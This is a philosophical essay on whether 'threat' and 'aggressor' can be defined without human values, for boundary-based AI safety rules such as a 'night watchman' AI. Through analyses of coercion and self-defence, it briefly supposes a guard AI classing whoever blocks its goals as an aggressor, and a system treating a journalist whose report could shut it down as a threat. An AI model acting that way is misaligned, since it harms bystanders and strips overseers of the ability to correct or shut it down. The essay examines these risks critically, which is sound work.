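# Can "Threat" and "Aggressor" Be Defined Without Defining Human Values?

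## The question and what it depends on

Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence (AI) would give a powerful system a short list of things it must never do to people, instead of a complete account of what people value. Some of these proposals base that list on boundaries. A boundary, which some writers call a membrane, separates the inside of an agent from its surroundings. Andrew Critch, whose essays brought the idea into AI safety, uses the term to mean "the approximate causal separation of regions" in a physical or abstract space. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) reproduces his examples, which include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. Critch has also defined boundaries mathematically, in terms of which variables can influence which others, and he treats boundaries as more fundamental than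 preferences. For example, a system can leave a bacterium's membrane intact without an account of what the bacterium wants.

David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as Davidad, hopes that a rule of this kind could get the first powerful AI systems through the most dangerous period while the harder work of teaching machines the rest of ethics continues. The writer Chipmonk collected his statements in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), where "MVP" is a software term for "minimum viable product". Dalrymple's conjecture, the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that the world's future course has certain features that people can understand and a system could feasibly hold at zero, and that human survival is very likely if these features stay near zero. His leading candidate for such a feature is the violation of boundaries. He has said that with this approach "we do not need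 to load much ethics or aesthetics" into the system. He also acknowledges that the system would probably do nothing about cancer, because it grows inside a person's boundary, though it would still keep people from dying of violence or pandemics.

### Why the rule needs an exception

A rule against crossing boundaries restrains only the system that follows it, but much of the violence Dalrymple has in mind would come from others. In the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), a reader asked whether withholding a cure from a dying person pierces that person's boundary. "Definitely not", Dalrymple answered, because failing to help is not a counterfactual impact. By the same reasoning, a system that watches a murder and does nothing has followed the rule. Another reader wanted a version that would also have the system help protect people from anyone who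 violates a boundary.

Moral philosophers know this structure well. Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the classic defence of a minimal state, held that rights are side constraints. They limit what each person may do, and nobody may violate one to reduce the total number of violations. In Eric Mack's example from *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), A may not kill B even if that is the only way to stop W from killing X, Y and Z.

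Some people who write rules for AI models have adopted this structure along with its drawback. The constitution for a "deontological agent" in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) forbids agents to violate moral constraints even to prevent similar or greater violations by others. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, contains a few absolute prohibitions of the same form. They forbid Claude to assist in a bioweapons attack but don't direct it to prevent one. Anthropic concedes that this looks unattractive in some cases, such as when undermining human oversight would stop another actor's far more dangerous attack. Claude should not undermine oversight even then, and the company accepts that for the sake of predictability.

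Dalrymple also wants a "night watchman", a single AI system that secures a baseline of safety for every citizen, human or AI, and does nothing further. In February 2023 he wrote that where powerful AIs with alien minds may arise, a watchman that can credibly threaten force is necessary, though perhaps it should only defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. But force against an attacker crosses the attacker's own boundary, so a watchman forbidden to cross any boundary could never use force. It needs a defence exception, a rule that lets an otherwise restrained system act against someone it classes as an aggressor or a threat.

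A designer might hope to avoid the exception by giving the system a score to maximize. Dalrymple sketched one in a 2022 tweet. The watchman's utility is the minimum, over all citizens, of how badly each one's boundaries suffer violation, counted as a negative number, together with any shortfall in access to natural resources. Leave the resources aside and write v_i for the violation that citizen i suffers. The score is then

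U = min over i of (−v_i).

Suppose an attacker is about to kill a victim, only lethal force will prevent it, and a killing counts as a violation of size d, the worst that anyone suffers. U = −d whether the watchman stands by and the victim dies or it kills the attacker, so the score gives no reason to prefer the victim. The score would also favour breaking an innocent bystander's arm if that saved the victim's life, since a broken arm is a smaller violation than a death. Any basis for singling out the attacker has to come from outside the formula, and people ordinarily use the word "aggressor" for it.

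Shields are a more promising substitute. *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024) recommends making people better at defending themselves, with encryption, vaccines and assistants that filter out manipulation. Strong encryption protects its owner without hurting anyone. Readers doubted that physical defences could do the same. One pointed out that people have used nearly every weapon to attack, and that even a shell of impenetrable matter would withstand impacts only up to some energy. Better shields would make the exception rarer, but probably not unnecessary.

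The word "threat" determines when the system may act, and "aggressor" determines against whom. Both words are easy to use without noticing. When Mack states Nozick's constraint, he writes of "(unprovoked)" killing, and that one word contains the whole exception for defence. *Protecting agent boundaries* analyses a case in which someone stabs a cat with a sword. In its analysis, there was a threat, the cat and sword collided, and the cat failed to defend itself. It therefore recommends, among other things, minimizing potential threats. When a reader asked what a "threat" is "in full generality", the author replied that the answer was not immediately clear.

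### Three questions about two words

Whether a machine could apply these words reliably breaks down into three questions.

1. Can anyone define the words in non-evaluative terms, so that a person or a program could apply them without judging anything to be good, bad, deserved or owed?
2. Can a system learn them from examples, without a separate account of values?
3. Does the learned concept hold up when a system optimizes against it, searching for actions or descriptions that score well on the concept as written?

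In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called concepts "thick" if they both describe and evaluate, such as "cruel", "courageous" and "selfish". Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate but describe very little. An act is selfish only if the agent puts herself ahead of others, so not every bad act is selfish. According to Pekka Väyrynen's *Thick Ethical Concepts* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams held that thick concepts are both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether one applies depends on how things are, and if it does, that often gives somebody a reason to act. "Aggressor" looks thick on this test, because it requires that someone do something to someone else and it usually gives a reason to resist. "Threat" is harder to classify, because a storm can be a threat without anyone condemning it.

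Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that a plain description can be enough to establish that a thick word like "rude" applies. Anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect must, she thought, accept that it is rude. If some description did the same for "aggressor", a programmer could write it down and leave values out. Her critics answer with words like "lewd". A person may agree that something is an overt sexual display and decline to condemn it, so the description captures at most a version of the word without the evaluation. That version might be enough for a defence exception, because a machine need not disapprove of anything to pick out the right cases. But those cases must have something describable in common, and philosophers dispute whether the cases under a thick word do.

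A system might also learn a word that nobody can define. The hopeful view is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth developed. A natural abstraction is a summary of the world that many different learners would arrive at because of how the world is structured. According to the hypothesis, as stated in *Natural Abstractions*, many cognitive systems learn to use similar ones. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives this view some mathematical support. It considers two agents who make identical predictions about the same environment but may explain them with different hidden variables. The paper gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that its own variables are a function of the other's, so that translation between the two is possible, and shows that without further assumptions no more general conditions would guarantee this. If "aggressor"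 named something that met those conditions, a machine's concept and a human one would correspond, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it does.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, called this obstacle a Humean degree of freedom. It is a point at which the boundary of a concept depends on what one values, so facts alone do not fix it. Yudkowsky (2016) writes in *Humean degree of freedom* that it appears whenever a quantity, label or concept "depends on the choice of utility function". His example is "important impact". If someone asks an AI to report any important impacts of an action, the answer depends on that person's preferences.

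*Value-laden*, an article in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, considers a cure for cancer that must have no bad side effects. A 5 per cent rise in a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone probably does not matter, but most people would call a 5 per cent rise in serotonin important if it noticeably changed the patient's emotional state. A system could model both changes perfectly and still fail to identify which one to avoid. Whether something is a "poison" also depends on values, since two people can agree on everything vodka does to the body and still disagree about whether it is a poison.

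Greater intelligence would not close the gap by itself either. According to Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, better learning will correct an AI's misunderstanding of general relativity, but a boundary that depends on values has to be specified separately. Examples can hide the problem. Programmers might teach a system that rocks and shoes are not people and that Alice, Bob and Carol are, but never think to include a cryonically suspended brain, which by many natural measures resembles a rock more than it resembles Alice. One commenter proposed building systems that defer to human judgement, or to the judgement humans would reach on reflection. Another feared that this only moves the unsolved problem into the part of the system that models humans. The argument is strongest against a learner that knows physics and biology and little else. It is weaker for present language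 models, because they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, which is full of evidence about what people care about.

To avoid having to define "bad impact", Arbital recommends having the AI minimize every impact, important or not, and check whatever remains with its operators. "Any impact" is simpler to describe and includes everything people care about. This works because the system responds to a false alarm by holding back. With a defence exception, it responds by using force. It will attack bystanders if it applies "threat" too widely and let attackers through if it applies the term too narrowly. A designer could restrict the exception to flagrant cases and accept the missed attacks, but would still have to say which cases are flagrant.

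Optimization adds a difficulty that neither a dictionary nor a set of examples reveals. Another reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* imagined Bob, who wants to hurt Steve in a world where an AI enforces Steve's boundary. Bob creates minds that Steve would care about and makes them suffer, but never tells Steve, so nothing inside the boundary changes. The reader added that the definition can be patched against this trick, but that patching every hole humans can find will probably be worthless against a clever AI that wants to hurt Steve. An exception for defence can also give the guard itself an incentive to misapply the definition, if classing whoever stands in its way as an aggressor makes its other goals easier to achieve.

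The three answers may well differ. Children learn to use "cruel" without a definition, so failure to define "aggressor" would not show that machines cannot learn it. A precise definition may be useless. One commenter noted that if a person's membrane is defined as their entire state, nobody can harm them without piercing it, but everyone also pierces everyone else's membrane constantly. A concept that sorts every ordinary case correctly may fail on the first case an adversary designs.

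### Two ways in which values can enter

The claim that a machine needs human values to recognize an aggressor can mean two things. The first is that the machine needs facts about what the parties want. A surgeon and an attacker with a knife both cut through skin, but the surgeon's patient has consented. Chipmonk found a similar need in the case of cells, which let in some viruses much as they let in nutrients. Without reference to preferences, Chipmonk could not tell what makes the two cases different. Such facts can be hard to learn, but a system could learn them without caring about anyone involved.

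Or it can mean that the machine needs a standard for judging the parties. Suppose two farmers claim the same field, and each regards the other's fence as an intrusion. A system that knew both their minds completely would still lack a rule for deciding whose field it is. Mack makes this point about Nozick, noting that "aggression itself" seems to need explaining in terms of a prior and independent account of people's rights. A definition is moralized if nobody can apply it without first settling what someone is entitled to or ought to do. The system could look up the answer in the land register, whose contents are also facts, but then somebody has already decided that the register is the standard.

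Critch's programme aims to avoid using even facts about people's preferences. A less demanding programme could let a system learn what people want, in the hope that it would not also need a theory of what they are owed. Arbital's account of value-laden concepts covers both needs, since it includes information about human goals and how to apply them.

### Five cases

Helen Frowe and Jonathan Parry begin the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) with a man who culpably tries to kill another out of jealousy. The victim can stop him only with a lethal grenade. Apart from strict pacifists, nearly everyone agrees that the victim may throw it. An exception for defence that covered only such cases would cause little trouble. In each of the following situations, by contrast, a system guards a person or a company and may intrude on others only under the exception.

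- A rival firm cuts its prices. If the cuts last, the company under the system's protection will lose its customers and go bankrupt. The rival knows this, and touches nothing the company owns.
- A journalist is about to publish an accurate report on the system itself, and the report may get it shut down. The party in danger is also the one that decides who counts as a threat.
- A driver's brakes have failed and the car is heading for a pedestrian. The driver has always maintained the car and driven with care. The philosopher Jeff McMahan uses a case much like this one, in which the pedestrian can survive only by blowing up the car with the driver in it.
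- A bailiff with a court order enters a debtor's home against the debtor's will and carries off the furniture. A camera would record much the same scene at a burglary.
- A passer-by is standing in the only way out of a burning building, unaware of the fire. The person trapped inside can get out only by knocking the passer-by down hard enough to injure them. The passer-by did not start the fire and is not even moving.

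## Philosophical analysis of "threat": worse off than what?

Most philosophical work on threats is about when one person coerces another, so it deals with demands such as "your money or your life". Nobody in these five cases demands anything, but the work still bears on the defence exception. To threaten someone is to propose making them worse off, and to be a threat to someone is to be likely to make them worse off. In both senses, somebody has to decide what "worse off" is compared with.

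### Nozick's conditions

Five years before *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick published an article called "Coercion" (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* traces its influence through almost all later analytic work on the subject. Nozick started from a definition by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and repaired it each time he found a counterexample. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, goes through the repairs. In the repaired version, P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if:

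1. P threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does A, and knows that he is threatening this.
2. The threatened consequence makes doing A a substantially less attractive choice for Q.
3. Part of P's reason for deciding on the consequence is that it makes doing A worse for Q.
4. Q does not do A.
5. Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely.
6. Q knows that P has made the threat.
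7. Q would be worse off defying P and suffering the consequence than giving in and avoiding it.

Several of these conditions each rule out one odd case. Suppose P shouts "One more step, and you are dead!" and means to shoot, but Q stops because he thinks P has noticed a loose rock overhead. P has not coerced Q, who thought he was heeding a warning, so Nozick requires that Q know about the threat. If Q understands the threat but stops only to spare P's feelings, P has not coerced him either, so Q's reasons also matter. If P says he will turn off his hearing aid unless Q stops talking, Q has a reason to stop but no harm to fear.

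The condition about P's reasons separates threats from warnings. An employer might announce that its plant will close if the workers vote for a union. The announcement is a threat if the employer made this commitment to deter the vote. It is a warning if the employer would rather close than deal with a union and says so only to inform people. If the employer has that preference but makes the announcement in the hope of deterring the vote, the classification is open to dispute.

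A guard could not use this list as it stands. P coerces Q only if Q gives in, so a robber whose victim refuses has coerced nobody. But a guard has to act before it knows how the victim will respond. The list also uses "threatens" in its first line without defining it. Anderson (2008) points out in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that, unless we assume we already know what a threat is, a bookseller who raises his prices may meet every condition Nozick places on the coercer.

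### Threats, offers and the baseline

A threat and an offer can use the same words. A robber in an alley and a pharmaceutical company could both propose "your money or your life", but the company's proposal might save the customer. Threats and offers also share the form "P will do this if and only if Q does that". They differ in how Q's prospects compare with a baseline, the situation used to judge whether the proposal makes Q worse off.

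Write c for how well off Q will be if he complies, r for how well off he will be if he refuses, and n for the baseline. Any proposal that gives Q a reason to comply has c > r. It is then

a threat if r < n, and an offer if r ≥ n.

Someone who refuses the robber gets hurt, and people who keep their wallets normally don't, so r is below n. Someone who turns down a travel agent gets no holiday, but people don't normally get free holidays, so r equals n. The test also counts what philosophers call "throffers" as threats. These are proposals that leave Q above the baseline if he accepts and below it if he refuses.

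Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Each adjective can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen, and these differ in his best-known example. An owner beats his slave every morning, for no reason connected with the slave's behavior. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs some service. Suppose, for illustration, that a beating is worth −10 to the slave, the service −2, and a morning with neither 0.

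| Baseline | n | If he refuses (r) | If he complies (c) | The proposal is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What usually happens: a beating | −10 | −10 | −2 | an offer |
| What morality requires: no beating | 0 | −10 | −2 | a threat |

The owner's words, his power and the slave's options are the same in both rows.

Nozick held that the owner is threatening the slave. His rule was that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers, and the slave would rather not be beaten at all. The rule doesn't always select the moral baseline. In another of Nozick's cases, a supplier who has always sold an addict his dose for $20 now demands that he also perform a disagreeable task. Morality, we may suppose, requires the supplier to provide no drug, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so that becomes the baseline and the supplier is threatening him.

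Michael Gorr proposed letting the recipient's preferences decide every case, since he saw no reason to consult them only when the other baselines disagree. But a worker may prefer to be paid for doing nothing, and a household may prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's test an employer who dismisses shirkers and a utility that disconnects non-payers are both making coercive threats. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion*, Gorr openly accepted that if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television-watching and Smith offers to stop for a fee, Smith is coercing Jones.

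A machine can estimate the statistical baseline from data, which makes it look safer, but the more regularly someone does harm, the less each new harm departs from that baseline. If a system guarding a woman predicted her husband's violence perfectly, it would count none of his blows as leaving her worse off than she was going to be anyway. Better prediction makes this problem worse, unless the designer excludes the husband's own conduct from the forecast.

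### Taking the proposer away

Harry Frankfurt proposed a baseline that does leave it out. According to the course's handout on his work, also titled *Coercion* (2026), Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is an unstable standard. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they were, but he is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt's "subtraction baseline" compares the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened.

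Suppose a loaf is worth 15 to a customer who has always paid 10 for it, and the baker now asks 13. The customer used to gain 5 on each loaf. He now gains 2 if he buys and nothing if he doesn't. If the baseline is the usual course of events, n = 5 and the baker's proposal is a threat. If the baseline is instead the baker's absence, the customer has no loaf and has spent nothing, so n = 0 and the proposal is an offer. Nearly everyone would call it an offer, and this baseline requires no view about the just price of bread.

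The slave case shows that we must also decide how much to remove. If we remove the owner, there are no beatings, so n = 0 and the proposal is a threat. If we remove only today's proposal, the slave gets his usual beating, so the proposal is an offer again. Causal definitions of harm in computer science require a similar choice of default action.

An employer who threatens dismissal is a harder case. *Coercion*, Kiener's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts two ultimatums: "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" and "Sleep with me or I will fire you". Suppose the job is worth 6 to the employee, dismissal leaves her at 0, and she would have kept the job without the ultimatum. If we subtract the employer completely, she never had the job, so n = 0 and both ultimatums are offers. If we subtract only the ultimatum, n = 6 and both are threats. The test compares refusal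 with the baseline, and she loses the same job by refusing either ultimatum, so no choice of what to subtract will separate them.

Frankfurt also thought that withholding a benefit can amount to a threat if the proposer has the recipient "in his power". The recipient must depend on the proposer, must need the benefit to avoid a serious loss, and must face an unfair or improper price. Sex is plainly an improper price for keeping a job, so these conditions might make that proposal a threat. But the condition about price is moral, and Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, notes that it makes wronging the victim a necessary part of coercion. He borrows a counterexample from Daniel Lyons, in which a donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing, and we may suppose that his demand is just, but he is still coercing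 the college.

### Worse off than one has a right to be

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) openly builds a moral judgement into the baseline. Wertheimer asks two questions about a proposal that P makes to Q. The first is whether P indicates that, if Q refuses, P will make Q worse off than Q ought to be. Wertheimer thinks this is often best understood as a question about whether P proposes to violate Q's rights. The second is whether Q has any reasonable choice but to give in, which depends on what P demands as well as what P threatens. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but would still have a reasonable alternative to committing murder.

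A baseline set by the person's rights distinguishes the two employers. An employee has no right to keep a job whose duties she neglects, but she does have a right not to lose it for refusing sex. This baseline also distinguishes cases in which the price and the buyer's need are the same. Michael Garnett compares two pharmacists who each ask $50 for a medicine. One runs a private business, while the other is corrupt and charges for something the customer is already entitled to. In *Coercion* (2018), Garnett argues that the word covers two overlapping concepts, one for a type of wrong and one for a type of harm to a life. The customer's entitlement necessarily matters only to the first concept.

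Wertheimer let the choice of baseline, moral or otherwise, depend on the purpose of the judgment, such as deciding whether to void a contract or excuse a crime. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), another course handout, gives the example of someone who offers to rescue a drowning man for $10,000. The proposal is an offer against the statistical baseline, on which the man drowns, but a threat against the moral baseline if the rescuer has a duty to save him for nothing. Wertheimer also recognised a third baseline, which depends on how the recipient experiences the proposal. A designer writing a defence exception wants to know when a system may use force, which is a moral question even before anyone chooses a baseline.

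Critics accuse accounts like Wertheimer's of circularity. People usually call something coercive as a step towards showing that it is wrong, or that someone may stop it. If it is coercive only because it violates a right, the argument assumes what it was supposed to establish. Zimmerman illustrates the problem with the dispute over whether capitalists coerce workers. Nozick held that a worker who must take a bad job or starve still chooses voluntarily, provided everyone else acted within their rights. On that view, the two sides would have to settle whether capitalism is just before they could ask whether it is coercive, and Zimmerman remarks that by then nobody would care about the second question. Anderson adds that sometimes an act is wrong because it is coercive, not the other way round.

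A defender of the moralized account can reply that it is circular only if the rights themselves come from a theory of coercion, and they need not. A court can establish that a debtor owes money, or that a customer has already paid for her medicine, without using the concept of coercion. Calling the conduct coercive adds that P used the prospect of violating the right to get something out of Q, who had no reasonable way to refuse. That bears on whether Q's signature binds her and whether she deserves blame. According to Kiener, opponents of moralized accounts often admit that they cannot explain directly when coercion invalidates consent or excuses wrongdoing.

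I think the reply is sound, but the definition avoids circularity only by relying on a separate list of rights. A programmer who hoped that defining "threat" would make such a list unnecessary would have to write the list first.

### Coercion without rights

Zimmerman tried to do without the list. He wanted to preserve the idea that coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom, and he thought a baseline of rights obscures this. His account keeps the normally expected course of events as the baseline in every case, though he sometimes reads this as what Q could have done for himself if P had made no proposal. It also requires a minimum of pressure, meaning that Q's utility from complying and escaping the penalty must exceed his utility from refusing and suffering it by at least some threshold. For the slave the difference is −2 − (−10) = 8. If someone says "Your $199 or I'll throw ink on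 your $200 white blazer", the difference is about a dollar, and Zimmerman admitted he had no clear view of where the threshold lies.

On this baseline the slave-owner makes an offer, as the table shows. Zimmerman accepts that but argues that offers can also be coercive. He counts P's offer to Q as coercive if P actively prevents Q from being in a feasible starting position that Q would strongly prefer to his actual one. The slave would much rather be free, and the owner stops him from freeing himself, so the offer is coercive even if someone else originally enslaved him.

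Zimmerman tests the idea by imagining an island with two factories, both offering jobs far worse than those on the mainland. One owner kidnaps Q, leaves him on the beach, and returns the next day to offer him a job that will keep him from starving. The other owner, who had no part in the kidnapping, reaches Q first and makes an equally bad offer. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit Q, but only the kidnapper coerces him. To reach that verdict, we need to know who put Q on the beach, but we don't need to know what a fair wage would be.

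An editor of the journal that published the paper suggested a harder pair of cases. In the first, P steals the car that Q needs to earn a living, then offers to return it if Q performs a moderately disagreeable task. In the second, Q had stolen the car from P, and P finds it years later, takes it back and makes the same offer. In both cases P has removed Q from a position that Q strongly prefers, and the only salient difference is who had a right to the car. Zimmerman replied that he wasn't sure what to say about the second case, and that some intuitions might have to give way to the theory. But a guard using his conditions would have to treat an owner who recovers stolen property the same way as a thief.

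Lyons's 1975 formula allowed either kind of baseline. P's offer is coercive if P knows that Q is reluctant, with good reason, to give what P asks in return, and Q knows either that Q has a right to the benefit on easier terms or that P would have given it on easier terms had P not seen a chance to trade. Lyons later compared five formulae from the literature. One relied completely on rights, two relied only on what would have happened if P had not wanted Q's compliance, and two, including his own, combined both kinds of baseline. He judged four of them quite inadequate and conceded that two odd cases posed a problem for his own. He ended by sketching an alternative to defining coercion.

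Zimmerman's word "prevents" can also be read so broadly that it covers almost everything. A factory owner who locks the gate prevents the unemployed from using the machines. In 1923 the legal theorist Robert Hale argued that every property right is a right to exclude others, backed by state force, and that because exclusion restricts what others can do, property and the markets built on it are coercive throughout. On Hale's view, a worker facing a bad wage offer is already under pressure from the law that keeps her out of the factory, so treating property law as a neutral baseline hides that coercion.

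Zwolinski (2026), in *Are Markets Coercive?*, observes that Hale's argument applies equally to rights over one's own body, so someone who refuses to donate a kidney would be coercing the patient who will die without it. He takes this to show that Hale defined coercion so broadly that the word no longer distinguishes arrangements worth criticising from others. He argues that libertarians made the opposite mistake by defining voluntary exchange as free of coercion, which leaves them unable to say why competitive markets are better than monopolies.

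Zwolinski's remedy is to identify coercion without moral judgement and then judge, in degrees, how much it matters. A company town is worrying because its workers have few alternatives and one firm holds the power, while a competitive market with a decent safety net usually is not. His definition relies on power backed by institutions, and a reader of his summary objected that a bandit coerces people without any institution behind him. The larger difficulty for a guard is that coercion, on this definition, is everywhere. To decide when to intervene, the guard must judge whose alternatives and vital interests count, and for how much.

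### Looking at the coercer

All of these accounts look mainly at how the victim's prospects change. Anderson thinks this leaves out what makes coercion possible. A man with a real gun and a child with an obvious water pistol may have the same intentions and speak the same words, but only the man can coerce anybody. Carrying out a threat after someone has refused also tends to be burdensome and pointless, so a rational victim might expect a rational threatener to back down. Anderson argues that threats still work because coercers usually have so much more power than their victims that punishing defiance is only a small burden.

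Anderson therefore starts from the coercer's power, above all the ability to use force or violence without suffering the same in return. People must avoid violence to achieve almost anything else, so someone who can inflict it can make it necessary for them to obey. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) contrasts this with the "pressure" approach that descends from Nozick. Anderson's approach requires no baseline, and it doesn't count the bookseller as a coercer because he has no such power over his customers. A bluffer still counts, since his bluff relies on the power of people who carry real guns.

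Anderson's account also separates coercion from wrongdoing. A policeman may stop a gunman by threatening to shoot him, much as the gunman threatened his victim. Anderson holds that both are coercing someone, and that we need a word for what they have in common to explain why the state may forbid private groups to enforce even noble aims in the same way. Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, also bases his account on asymmetries of power, but he aims to explain what makes coercion objectionable.

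A program might well be able to recognise a gun, a locked door or a threat of injury. Anderson doubts that any account can be completely free of value judgements, and claims only that his needs fewer contentious ones. He regards physical force as the central case but not the only one. He says economic power and social status probably come next, and extending the account to them would bring back some of the disputes about markets that it had avoided.

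### The price-cutter, the journalist and the bailiff

Nozick's full definition excludes the price-cutting rival because the rival makes no demand. But a silent assassin makes no demand either, so a guard cannot rule out a threat just because no one has made a demand. It has to determine directly whether the company will be worse off.

Frankfurt's subtraction wrongly classifies the rival as a threat, because the company would be thriving if the rival vanished. The test worked for the baker because his customers would have no bread from him if he vanished. The expected course of events gives no stable answer, since it depends on whether the forecast already included the price cut. Under Anderson's emphasis on force, the rival is not a threat, as long as nobody extends that emphasis to economic power.

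Intention is another non-moral fact that might help define a threat. Grant Lamond, who also criticizes baselines, holds that a coercive threat proposes an action because the recipient would not welcome it. Most firms cut prices to win customers, while a predatory firm may cut them to ruin a competitor, and evidence could distinguish the two. But that would not settle which firm a guard may stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a host who seats a social rival between two dreary guests to annoy him, and the host hardly needs a moral justification for doing so.

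The journalist uses no force, so a test based on force clears the journalist too. The subtraction test does not, because without the journalist there would be no report and the system would keep running. The case becomes harder if the journalist offers to suppress the report for a payment. In one version, the system's owner would lose 10 from publication and 2 from paying. If the journalist would otherwise publish, the expected baseline is −10 and the proposal is an offer, with the same numbers as the slave-owner's. If the owner has no right to keep an accurate report secret, the moral baseline is also −10. Most people would still call the proposal blackmail. Some defenders of moralized accounts therefore add that a threat can be illegitimate when it improperly links a permissible act to a demand, but "improperly" is another moral term.

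Force doesn't distinguish the bailiff from a burglar, because the bailiff uses as much of it as a burglar might. Both also leave the debtor worse off than if they had never come, since the debtor would have kept the furniture. Compared with the expected course of events, the bailiff doesn't make the debtor worse off, because everyone expects the seizure after a court order, but the same is true of a burglar who robs the same street every week. In Zimmerman's example of the two cars, too, only a right distinguishes one taking from the other. A guard with a database of court orders could tell the bailiff from the burglar without error, but only because somebody had already decided whose documents count, as with the farmers' land register.

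## Philosophical analysis of "aggressor": rights, fault and bystanders

Philosophers of self-defence would say that the burglar, unlike the bailiff, is liable to defensive force, meaning that harming him in someone's defence would not wrong him. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, distinguishes liability from desert. If a man deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody is in danger, but there may be no such reason if he is merely liable.

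Being liable to harm also differs from being harmed as the lesser evil. An engineer who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one may be justified, but that one person keeps the right not to be killed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people think those harmed in this way have a claim to compensation, whereas a jealous attacker who gets hurt has no complaint. So a guard might sometimes have good reason to harm someone who is not an aggressor. A defence exception needs to specify who has lost the ordinary protection, and the main theories of self-defence differ on this.

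### How little has to be true of an attacker

In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson asks whether an attacker's fault is what makes it permissible to kill him. In her first case, a driver who has long hated you is chasing you around a meadow in a truck. You have an anti-tank gun, and nothing else will stop him. You may blow up the truck. In the second case, the driver is not at fault, because a villain has injected him with a drug that makes him temporarily crazy. Thomson thinks you may still shoot, which means the driver's fault was not what made it permissible in the first case.

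In Thomson's third case, you are lying on your deck when a villain pushes a fat man off the cliff above. If he lands on you, he will crush you and survive. You can shift your awning so that he bounces off onto the road below, which will kill him. The man is an innocent threat, who endangers you without fault or choice and without doing anything. Thomson thinks you may shift the awning, so aggression is not essential to the permission to kill either. The three cases have in common only that each man will kill you unless you kill him. She sees nothing odd in saying that a falling man kills, just as a piano that lands on Alfred kills him without committing an act of aggression.

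That definition contains no evaluative words, and a program could in principle apply it. Thomson rejects it. Once you raise the anti-tank gun, the hostile driver can truthfully say that you will kill him unless he kills you. If that were enough, he could shoot first and plead self-defence, which she calls "a bad joke". Under the purely causal test, both people count as attackers in any fight in which the victim can fight back.

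So she adds a right. Her argument about each of the three men runs as follows.

1. You have a right that he not kill you.
2. If he kills you, he will violate that right.
3. If you do not kill him, he will kill you.
4. Therefore he has no right that you not kill him.

The hostile driver cannot use the same argument against you. His first premise would be false, because he lost his right when he drove at you. Thomson also holds that a third party may act on the permission as well as the victim, because it rests on the impersonal fact that a right is about to be violated. A system that guards someone else would be such a third party.

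On Thomson's account, the pedestrian or her guard may kill the driver whose brakes have failed, because he is about to kill her and has no right to. Critics reply that this makes rights too easy to violate, since a falling boulder has no right to kill anyone either, yet nobody thinks boulders violate rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia sketches a reply that draws on Frances Kamm. Only moral agents have duties, which excludes boulders, and an agent can fail in a duty without exercising agency. For example, someone who promised to meet a friend for lunch and forgot has broken the promise, even though people don't forget on purpose.

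### Whether the person had a choice

Michael Otsuka thought that Thomson's falling man should have the same protection as someone who is merely nearby. His *Killing the innocent in self-defense* (1994) considers bystanders, innocent threats and innocent aggressors. According to *Refuting Otsukas MET* (Smith, 2023), he defines a bystander as someone who neither endangers you nor is responsible for whatever does. An innocent threat endangers you involuntarily. An innocent aggressor means to kill you but is not responsible for meaning to, perhaps because of mental illness. As *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (Crooked Timber, 2003) describes the argument, Otsuka starts with the bystander and moves to the other cases in steps, arguing at each step that nothing morally relevant has changed. Nearly everyone agrees that you may not kill a bystander to save your own life. If Otsuka is right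 about each step, you also may not kill the falling man, who is an innocent threat, or the man whose drink somebody spiked, who is an innocent aggressor.

McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, defends Otsuka's argument and tests it on a harder case. A soldier in a just war faces a boy of about twelve whose captors have abducted, brutalized, deceived and drugged him. The boy is not responsible for what he is about to do, so Otsuka's argument implies that the soldier may not kill the boy in self-defense. Most people have the intuition that killing such a person is permissible, and McMahan admits that he shares it. He thinks it comes from confusing permission with excuse, and from applying to innocent people what we rightly believe about ordinary attackers.

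Helen Frowe, in *Defensive Killing* (2014), objects that Otsuka overlooks a difference between the two killings. Someone who kills a bystander to save himself uses her, for example as a shield. Someone who kills the falling man only removes a danger, and would be just as well off if the man vanished. McMahan answers with a case in which nobody is used. A murderer is aiming at a victim, and an innocent woman stands between them. The victim's gun is too weak to shoot through her, so he must shoot her out of the way before he can shoot the murderer. The victim would be better off if she had never been there, yet killing her seems plainly wrong. If it is wrong, a killing is not permissible just because it merely removes someone.

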